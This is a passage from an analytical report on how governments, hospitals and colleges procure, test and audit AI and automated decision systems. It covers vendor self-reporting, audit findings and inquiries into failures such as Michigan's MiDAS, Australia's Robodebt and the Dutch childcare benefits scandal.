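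In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, argue that this reliance on vendors was a more important finding than the hallucinations. They also cite the Investigative Journalism Foundation's finding that one approved vendor had used testimonials from nonexistent doctors. Supply Ontario has since required yearly security reports in all its current scribe contracts and agreed to require bias test results in future AI purchases. These changes may have come too late for some vendors, because Supply Ontario (2026) invited new ones to apply in January, four months before the audit appeared.

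A vendor's declaration is useful if the vendor knows the answer and would face consequences for lying. A company knows which country its servers are in, and a buyer that catches it in a false statement may be able to end the contract. But a company that has never tested its AI scribe on patients with strong accents does not know how well the product handles them, so it can declare in good faith that the product is fair and be wrong.

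American cities and states have tried to get more information from vendors by asking them all the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public organizations, publishes a FactSheet with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 completed FactSheets. Two reviewers scored how much the answers disclosed on a scale of 1 to 3 and settled disagreements by discussion.

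Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on that. But 21 gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing," without describing the test cases. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so an agency could not compare two products. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report, which doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

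Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten in the public sector. Several vendors saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise. They also worried that competitors would read their answers, since the coalition publishes many of the forms and public-records laws can expose what companies send to governments. Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on.

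These reasons explain the missing information about training data better than the missing test results. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can count the chatbot's wrong answers, and publishing the count would reveal little about its methods. Some vendors may have had no results, or bad ones. They also had little to lose by leaving the answer out, because the coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the content. If agencies treated a missing result as a bad one, vendors with good results would have a reason to publish them.

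The 39 FactSheets come from vendors that chose to deal with the coalition and may not be typical. A number missing from a public form also does not prove that an agency bought without seeing one, because a vendor may share its results privately later. Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet is most useful as the start of a conversation. One agency employee said a vendor had answered imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship."

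### What certificates and paid assessors can vouch for

When a vendor's answers are vague, agencies often rely on certificates instead, and Kuehnert and colleagues name two common kinds. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor describes the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. The "Type 2" version that Ontario asked for also covers whether those controls worked over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate means an outside body has found that the company follows it.

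Both certificates matter a great deal for a product that records medical appointments, but neither auditor compares an AI scribe's notes with what the patient said. A vendor could hold both and sell a scribe that records the wrong drug in every note. Kuehnert and colleagues found no comparable certificate for a model's behavior, bias or suitability for a particular job.

Buyers need expertise even to use a security audit report. Supply Ontario's evaluators checked whether the SOC 2 reports had arrived on time and whether the auditors had noted any exceptions, but not whether the controls in the reports covered the risks specific to AI.

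For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities. Some wanted an outside program to vet AI products for them. Such a program could measure accuracy. For example, an assessor might run an AI medical scribe on 300 recorded appointments, compare each note with the recording, and report how many notes had a wrong drug or a missing diagnosis.

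A clinic would still have to decide whether that number was low enough, and check whether its own patients resembled those in the recordings and whether the vendor had changed the model since. An assessor can state which version it tested and on whom, but cannot promise the same result for a different version or clinic. There is also no agreed test to certify against. Officials at NIST, the US standards agency, said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the services vary so much, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

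If vendors choose and pay the assessor, it may lose business by failing many of their products. The contractor that ran US background checks had a similar incentive. A group of hospitals or cities could avoid this problem by hiring the assessor themselves and sharing the cost and the results. Some of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study pay outside consultants for strategic advice such as market research, but this doesn't replace testing the product.

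### Who can judge the answers

A vendor's statistics do not help a buyer that cannot interpret them. An employee whom Johnson and colleagues call Jennifer said that her city asks vendors for statistics such as R-squared, which measures how well a model's predictions fit the data. She asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" The guides available to cities deliberately leave that decision to each city. Another participant's team had bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information. The vendor had not raised the subject, and nobody on the team had known to ask.

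Vendors refused to give the cities accuracy figures for separate demographic groups or to say whether they would train their models on the cities' data. An IT director whom the study calls Rebecca turned down a product after its vendor called basic performance information "proprietary." She could do this because her city required an AI review before any purchase. In other cities the reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and some purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Hiring better evaluators would not have been enough in those cases, because the city relied on a product that its own reviewers had doubts about.

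Johnson and colleagues found their participants through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. The participants were employees who already worked on technology or purchasing and were willing to discuss it with researchers. Smaller places are probably less well prepared, since participants from smaller cities most often felt behind.

Large, well-funded agencies have this problem too. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. It read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at these agencies and the Department of Commerce. All five agencies reported too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, officials buying a system to help process benefits claims said they had struggled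 to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so the sample cannot show how common the staff shortage is across the government. Officials also have a reason to blame difficulties on a lack of staff. Still, their account fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity.

Another Ontario purchase shows that a buyer can overlook a weakness even when the vendor points it out. The province's AI Directive instructs ministries and provincial agencies to choose AI products trained on representative data and to test them with diverse users. It also calls for products that can "transparently describe reasoning and/or confidence." The ministry responsible for the directive bought a face-matching service that Ontarians will use to confirm their identity when they access government services online.

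The vendor had tested the service on 214 people, a group it described as "too small" in its own 2022 report. A community that makes up 5% of the population would account for about 11 of them. A later test of whether the system could detect fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either report and, at the time of the audit, had no plan for more representative testing. The product was also proprietary and gave little insight into how it reached its decisions, contrary to the directive.

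The vendor had disclosed the weakness, so secrecy cannot explain this. The ministry's staff may not have understood why the sample mattered, as Cohen and Levinthal would suggest, or the ministry may have cared more about having a test report on file than about the results, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. The audit does not establish which explanation is right. The ministry has since told the auditor that it is introducing the service in phases, with testing by diverse users and an option to appear in person. The auditor has not yet verified this.

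### Buying without an evaluation

Ontario's competition had faults, but it also had criteria, test recordings and clinicians to score the notes. Johnson and colleagues conclude that US cities usually get AI without a formal competition. An employee may sign up for a free chatbot or pay for a subscription with a city purchasing card. A company or university may donate a product. A city may also "piggyback" by joining a contract that another government negotiated, often without changing its terms.

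Rules that exempt cheap purchases from review made sense when price was a reasonable guide to risk, but an AI subscription can cost very little and still help write letters to thousands of residents. One purchasing director said her city uses dollar value to identify its riskiest projects. In one city, IT staff often learned about low-cost AI tools only after a department had bought them. Most proposals for better AI purchasing focus on formal competitions, so they would not affect these purchases.

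Cities that piggyback on another city's contract may all be relying on whatever testing the first city did. Similarly, thousands of clinicians can choose from the Ontario list based on the same two recordings.

AI can also arrive in software that an organization already has. Cities told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors added AI features under existing contracts and would not let the cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. GAO describes a federal case in which a vendor added a chatbot to a maintenance-tracking product that GSA had bought, though GSA had never asked for one. If an agency has not stated what it needs a chatbot to do, it has no standard for deciding whether the chatbot works.

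Haste can also limit what an agency is allowed to test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which did not let it require the vendor to test and improve the tool after purchase. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, staff often had to sign a contract before they could try a product, and several regretted the terms once problems appeared.

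### Lessons that agencies do not record

A buyer that cannot test a product well can still learn from its earlier purchases and from other buyers. GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed systematically collected such lessons, because their policies did not require it.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had paid for SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department dropped it in January 2023, after officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Their decision shows that overtrust is not inevitable. But the officials did not write down what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI projects for suicide prevention.

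FEMA staff noticed that a system for assessing storm damage from aerial images had trouble telling different types of homes apart. They also expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of it, so an employee using the system in a new region would have had no written warning. FEMA renewed the contract for another 12 months. Homeland Security has since told GAO that the system is no longer in use.

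Other programs improved with experience. Early contracts for Maven, a military system that picks out potential targets in images, had no clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to account. They later added performance measures and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. GSA runs reliability tests on AI models before it signs multiyear contracts. Neither method requires an agency to know how to build a model, which fits Kelman's argument.

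Federal guidance from April 2025 already tells agencies to share what they learn through a common online collection, and says that test data should resemble the agency's real work and be inaccessible to the vendor. Agency officials told GAO that they had been working out on their own how to buy AI. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start recording their lessons, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

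## Audits and independent tests of systems in use

Outsiders can check whether an organization knows how well its AI system works, or they can test the system themselves. Government auditors mostly check what the organization knows. They read policies and records, interview staff, and often find that nobody tested the system or that nobody kept proof of a test. An untested system can still be accurate. A failed test shows that a system makes mistakes, but not that the mistakes hurt anyone, since staff may have caught them.

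### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit drew up a list of basic requirements for algorithms in 2021 because the Dutch government had none. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) checked nine algorithms in use against that list. Six of the nine failed at least one requirement. The court had picked algorithms that had a large impact on the public or carried a high risk of irresponsible use, so the result doesn't show what share of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

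Six of the organizations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. That is a serious security problem, since someone could corrupt the data, but it doesn't mean that six of the nine algorithms gave wrong answers. An algorithm with poor access controls can still calculate housing benefits correctly.

The passport-photo algorithm is a clearer case of an organization being unable to evaluate its AI. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the algorithm, which judges whether a photo is good enough for a passport, and could not independently verify that it judged correctly. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination. If the algorithm rejected good photos of dark-skinned people more often than good photos of other people, the office might never find out. Staff could run a basic test without much technical difficulty by judging a few hundred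 photos themselves and comparing their decisions with the algorithm's for different groups of people. But the office had not agreed with its contractor on who was responsible for what, and the government's migration directorate had the same problem.

The police had not checked for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The lack of a check does not show that the forecasts were biased.

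The court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), names the three algorithms that passed. One matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations and another checks benefit payments. The third helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, so an organization can partly automate a serious decision and still keep the system under control.

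The minister in charge of digital policy promised to fix the shortcomings. The court called the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with that promise.

### What Dutch organizations knew in 2024

Two years later, the court (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organizations about every AI system they were using, had tried or had dropped in the previous five years. All of them answered, and they listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use. The full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), gives figures for two gaps in the organizations' knowledge.

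| Question | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the organization weighed the system's risks? (433 systems) | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| Did it know what results the system had achieved? (120 systems in use) | 65% | 35% | – |

The court summarizes the first row by saying that 54% of the systems had no demonstrable risk assessment. That is about 234 systems, but organizations confirmed that there was no assessment for only about 121 of them. For the rest, they could not say whether one existed. If the answers were right, the true share without an assessment is between 28% and 54%.

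The second row is more relevant to overtrust. For about 42 systems in daily use, the organization did not know whether the system had met its expectations. Even the 65% may overstate what organizations knew about accuracy, because the benefit they most often hoped for was efficiency, and an office can know that a system saves time without knowing how often it is wrong.

A risk assessment also differs from a performance test. The assessments in the survey ranged from privacy reviews to checklists that organizations had written themselves, and even a thorough privacy review may not measure how many fraud alerts are false.

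Organizations rated 30 of their systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and about a third of those had no risk assessment. The real number of high-risk systems may be larger. The court's English summary, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), points out that organizations have an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. An organization can also rate a system too low in good faith because it has not examined the system closely.

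The court did not check any of the answers, so organizations may have forgotten systems or claimed assessments that they never finished. On the other hand, 167 of the 433 systems were still experiments, and not yet knowing the results of an experiment is less alarming. The figure for the 120 systems in use is therefore more worrying, although it is smaller.

### Missing records in US agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must take extra precautions, including testing the AI before they use it and assessing its effects. Each agency's inspector general, an internal but independent watchdog, can check whether the agency follows these rules.

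In September 2026, the inspector general for tax administration reported on AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The report's main result on testing, quoted in Bracken (2026), *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, was that one of five AI uses had documents describing the procedures used in testing, and the other four "did not have any testing documentation." Those four may still have been tested. IRS managers said they had checked the data for their AI uses, and the inspectors accepted that checks had taken place. They criticized the IRS for neither writing the checks down nor doing them in a standard way.

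The checks also concerned data quality, or whether the data was complete and suited to the purpose. A model can make bad predictions from excellent data, so even complete records of these checks would not have given the IRS an error rate. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency uses AI for hundreds of purposes, so five cases are too few to describe the agency as a whole.

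Even if the IRS ran every check, without records nobody can repeat the old test after the model changes and compare the results. IRS policy calls for processes to measure the continuing performance of high-impact AI, which is hard to do without a first measurement to compare against. The IRS agreed to standardize and document its checks.

The IRS did collect data on how its chatbots performed, but the same inspector general found the data unreliable, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* The inspector general also wanted the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat tools in its debt-collection service, according to Glover (2026) in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*. Unreliable data can be worse than none because managers may trust it. For example, if an agency counted every conversation that ended as a question answered,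 taxpayers who gave up would improve the chatbot's score.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small companies, was further behind. Its inspector general found in the same month that the agency had not finished an AI strategy or convened its AI governance board. It had also left a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans off its inventory. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent," according to the advisory quoted in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

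If the managers are right, the stricter rules on testing do not apply, so the SBA had the same incentive as the Dutch organizations to rate its system as less risky. The advisory does not establish that this was the SBA's motive. It also does not report any test of the fraud model, so it gives no evidence of whether the model is accurate. The SBA agreed to all six recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

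An inspector can ask an agency only about the systems it knows it has. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that the Small Business Administration did not consistently report its AI uses. The Department of Agriculture relied on its offices to report their own AI once a year and had listed about 84 uses. Its inspector general warned that self-reporting "can create a false sense of security," according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. Such self-reporting resembles a vendor's self-attestation, except that the people reporting work for the organization that relies on their reports.

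There is some evidence that a shortage of experts contributed to these problems. GAO told the IRS to identify the skills it needs for AI and to plan how to fill the gaps. But the inspectors also describe choices made by officials. IRS officials "did not prioritize" documenting their checks. The Department of Agriculture put adopting AI ahead of security and governance controls, MeriTalk reports, and missed an April 2026 deadline for basic risk management of its critical systems. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, where staff use AI chat tools in clinical work, the inspector general found that leaders' wish to reduce "barriers to innovation" had influenced their decisions on oversight, according to FedScoop.

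### A regulator that found too little

Regulators can also lack the ability to evaluate AI. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

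The New York State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement of the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department had reviewed a group of companies and found almost nothing wrong. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found many more possible violations, so the difference must come from how the reviewers looked or what they counted as a problem.

Some of the possible violations may not be real. The law does not apply if the software plays only a minor part in the decision, so an outsider who finds no bias audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law or was exempt. The department could have asked the companies, but a regulator that finds few problems has little reason to ask.

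The department also relied heavily on complaints. These are as weak a guide here as appeals are to wrongly refused benefits, because applicants who never learn that software ranked them low will not know to complain about it.

The audits that the law requires compare how often a tool favors candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They do not measure whether the people it favors are good at the job, so a tool that picked candidates at random would do well. Even with full compliance, employers would not learn from these audits how well their tools choose candidates.

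### How many hospitals test their models

The evidence from hospitals is more direct, because researchers have asked how many hospitals test their predictive models and have also tested a widely used model themselves. These models estimate risks such as a patient deteriorating on the ward or returning after discharge.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. It found that 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

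Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built some of their own, belonged to a larger health system or had high profit margins. This roughly fits the theories of evaluation capacity, since a test costs a small hospital as much as a large one, and staff who build models already know how to test them. But hospitals that build models may mainly be testing those, in which case the survey would be weaker evidence of how carefully they check the models they buy.

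Testing seems to have become more common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief from the federal health department, reports that about four fifths of hospitals using predictive AI tested it for accuracy in 2024, and about three quarters tested it for bias. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer yes whether it had tested a model on 30 patients or 30,000.

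### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known local validation in an American hospital tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, offered hospitals the model, which scored each patient's risk and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers published a large test.

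Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from other patients than Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

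Staff who use such a model will notice its false alarms much more easily than the cases it misses. A nurse who answers eight alerts and finds one case of sepsis soon learns that most alerts are false. When the model misses a patient, no alert appears. Staff may treat the patient without ever looking up the score, and nobody counts the miss. Hospital staff could therefore be annoyed by the false alarms and still believe that the model catches nearly every case.

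A hospital has to run a deliberate test to find the cases its system misses, but the test doesn't have to be huge. It would need about 85 patients with sepsis to estimate the share of missed cases to within ten percentage points. About 7% of the stays in Michigan involved sepsis. At that rate, the test would take roughly 1,200 stays, or about five months at a hospital with 3,000 admissions a year. Someone would also have to establish which patients had sepsis, and doctors do not always agree on that.

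The two sets of figures could differ even if Epic was honest. A model can do worse at a new hospital because the patients differ, and researchers can define sepsis in different ways. Measured accuracy also depends on which of the model's scores are counted. The original model treated a doctor's order for antibiotics as a warning sign, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point may be correct but useless. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study at Michigan, found that the model's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection.

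Epic has since changed the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, STAT, 2022). The 2021 results therefore don't show how well the current version works. If each hospital trains its own version, a test at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model works at another, and hospitals have to do more of the testing themselves.

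### What a buyer can repair

A test may reveal a fault that the buyer has no power to fix. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the early warning systems that colleges use to predict which students may not finish their programs, so that advisors can offer help. A college that buys such a system usually controls only part of it.

| The vendor decides | The college can still change |
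|---|---|
| Which facts about students the model uses | The student data it supplies |
| What counts as success | The score below which it flags a student |
| Which past records the model learns from | Adjustments to the scores after the model produces them |
| Whether to favor accuracy or fairness in training | What advisors do with the list |

McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test six methods for making predictions fairer. They used a research model in place of a vendor's product and, to match the terms of a typical contract, did not change or retrain it. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another but did not consistently reduce the disparities. Two methods favored groups that were already better off, because they classified groups as disadvantaged based on their size. Small, marginalized groups remained poorly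 served.

Adjusting the scores can achieve little because of a mathematical limit. When two groups of students finish college at different rates, no method can make the scores equally reliable for both groups and also equalize their error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Suppose a model gives every student either a 90% or a 50% chance of finishing, both numbers are accurate in both groups, and the college flags everyone with a 50% chance. The group with the lower finishing rate has a larger share of students at 50%, so a larger share of its eventual finishers is wrongly flagged.

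| | Group A (200 students) | Group B (200 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a 90% chance | 150 | 50 |
| Students with a 50% chance, all flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Students who will not finish | 40 | 80 |
| Of those, flagged for help | 25 (63%) | 75 (94%) |
| Students flagged who would have finished anyway | 25 | 75 |

The model's scores are accurate, but the college misses 15 of the 40 struggling students in Group A and only 5 of the 80 in Group B. To help Group A, it could flag more of the group's students who have a 90% chance of doing fine. These 150 students all have the same score, so the college would have to choose among them at random. Flagging 120 of them would find about 12 more students who need help and make the two groups' rates nearly equal. It would also add about 108 students who were doing fine, and the advisors' list would grow from 200 names to 320. If the advisors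 only had time for 200, many struggling students in both groups would get no help.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the fairness figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. The term does not imply deceit, because a college could produce this result by working hard to improve the only numbers it can change. The college in the example needs better information about Group A, such as recent attendance, but the vendor decides whether the model uses it.

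A local test is worthwhile even if the buyer can't retrain the model, because the buyer can respond in other ways. The model in the study consistently gave international students the highest predicted success rates, so a college might worry that it overlooks some who are struggling. Advisors could contact all new international students in the first month, whatever their scores. The college could also ask for better data in the next contract or stop using the system. To choose among these options, it has to know whom the model misses, which a local test can show.

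The study covers one college and simulates the limits of a contract instead of testing a vendor's live product. A vendor that cooperated with its customers could fix some of the faults the researchers had to work around.

### From errors to harm

None of these audits and tests measured how many people an AI system had harmed. The Michigan researchers counted the patients that the sepsis model missed, but doctors may have noticed those infections without it. The Dutch court warned that an unverified photo algorithm could discriminate, but did not report that it had done so.

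An outsider would need more than the total number of suspensions to evaluate the SBA's fraud detection. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers linked to $10 billion in suspected fraud. Palantir, a data-analysis company, signed a $300,000 deal with the SBA in January 2026 for a fraud-prevention pilot. The suspension total does not show how many suspensions began with an AI flag or how many were mistaken. If 1% were mistaken, more than 1,500 borrowers would have been wrongly suspended.

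Testing the fraud model alone would not show how many honest borrowers the agency harms. Suppose the model flags 10,000 loans and 1,000 of the flags are wrong. If staff review the flags well and clear 700 of those loans, they suspend 300 honest borrowers. If 200 of them get the decision reversed before they lose anything, 100 are harmed. With careless reviewers and no appeals, all 1,000 would be harmed. To estimate the actual number, the agency would have to reopen a random sample of suspensions and recheck the facts.

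An organization would also need to know what would have happened without the model. Staff working alone might suspend more honest borrowers or miss more fraud. The Dutch auditors raised this point about the Social Insurance Bank, which had stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Stopping may still have been the right choice if the algorithm was bad, but the bank could know this only if it had measured the errors with and without it.

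## Official inquiries into failures

Courts, royal commissions and parliamentary committees start after something has gone wrong, whereas auditors usually examine a system that is still running. These inquiries can often obtain internal emails, legal advice and testimony. Their cases do not show how often systems fail, and rarely show whether people doing the same work without the system made fewer mistakes.

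Michigan's unemployment fraud system and Australia's Robodebt applied fixed rules, so neither was AI in the current sense. The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to score benefit claims. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 involve false facts or references that came, or very probably came, from generative AI.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2011, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and its contractors began building software to decide as much of each benefit claim as possible without staff. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, followed logic trees, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling. The software recorded fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers.

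The Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how the software flagged a discrepancy in someone's records, sent a questionnaire, decided whether the person had committed fraud, and began collecting the money from their wages and tax refunds. Government Technology reports that the software decided cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including some that went back to 2007.

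The agency also averaged people's wages over a quarter. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, the $6,000 comes to about $460 a week, so the worker seems to have earned wages in every week they claimed benefits.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them had found it wrong 93% of the time. The agency's director, Dale (2023), later repeated the 93% figure in a letter to the state auditor. That figure appears to come from a review of more than 20,000 cases that the system had decided alone, so it does not apply to all 53,633.

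Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, a lower rate of 47.5%.

The difference suggests that staff caught some of the computer's mistakes, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff involvement gave little protection against a bad rule, because an employee who followed the agency's practice would have accepted averaged wages. The original decision had relied on those averages in 72% of the reversals.

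Some of the people whose cases the agency reversed may have worked while claiming benefits. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed cases that relied on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. A reversal therefore meant that the agency could not support its accusation, but did not establish innocence. The reviews also covered only decisions from the MiDAS years, so they cannot show whether staff had wrongly accused fewer people before then.

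Appeals could have warned the agency that its fraud findings were unreliable. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That was reason enough to recheck a random sample of findings, though it did not prove that 92% of all findings were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many could not appeal in time and the agency got less feedback about its mistakes.

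The agency's staff were able to find the errors, since they did so when the agency reviewed the cases in 2016. They may have had little time to look earlier. A contractor reported in September 2014 that old cases took up a third of the agency's workload and that the backlog would continue.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the people affected. A court approved it in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped. Michigan is replacing the software for $78 million. Dale wrote that the new system would give the agency easier access to its own data, which suggests that the old one made its decisions harder to check.

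### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in July 2015, used nearly the same shortcut as Michigan's automatic fraud decisions. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported every two weeks. People with irregular work could then appear to owe money even if they had reported every payment correctly. The method was a fixed calculation and used no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that it produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income.

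Government lawyers identified the legal problem before Human Services sent any debt notices. According to the commission's report, as summarized in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, Human Services described the plan in June 2014 in an internal document that did not mention the law as an obstacle. It told the Department of Social Services about the plan in October. Social Services asked for legal advice and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation." The commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

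According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries, but the Robodebt scheme ran until 2019. barnoldlaw's legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the royal commission also criticized the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, which both oversee government departments.

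The head of the commission, Catherine Holmes, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy. In the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes describes a rushed scheme, little interest in whether it was legal, and public servants who tried very hard to help ministers find savings. Holmes also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

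According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, about A$4,000 each. An overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA (2024), says that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and the prime minister apologized. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

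### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored each application's risk of being inaccurate. The model was "self-learning," meaning it could change how it worked based on experience, without a programmer specifying each change.

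Officials then manually reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores. According to Amnesty International, they got no information about why the model had scored a claim as risky. An official who opened a file and found only a missing signature could not tell whether the model had detected something serious or had reacted to the parent's nationality. An essay in the AI Incident Database describes officials hastily marking flagged claims from parents with dual nationality as fraudulent. If the model learned from those decisions, each mistake would have made the next one more likely.

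Managers knew more than the reviewers did because they controlled the data. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory* explains that the tax authority should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014. In May 2018 it still held this data on about 1.4 million people. Deleting the data on time would not have required skill in testing models, but it might not have removed all the bias, since a model can sometimes infer nationality from other facts, such as a postal code.

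*Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a 2022 Politico article, reports that debts to the tax authority pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty and that authorities took more than a thousand children into foster care. The Dutch government resigned and, Dachwitz reports, accepted a fine of €2.75 million for its use of the nationality data. The model was only partly responsible for this harm. It influenced whom officials suspected, but officials decided to penalize families on suspicion alone. A fairer model would have changed which families were suspected without making the penalties less harsh.

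### Invented references

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Part of the job was to check the system's code against the law.

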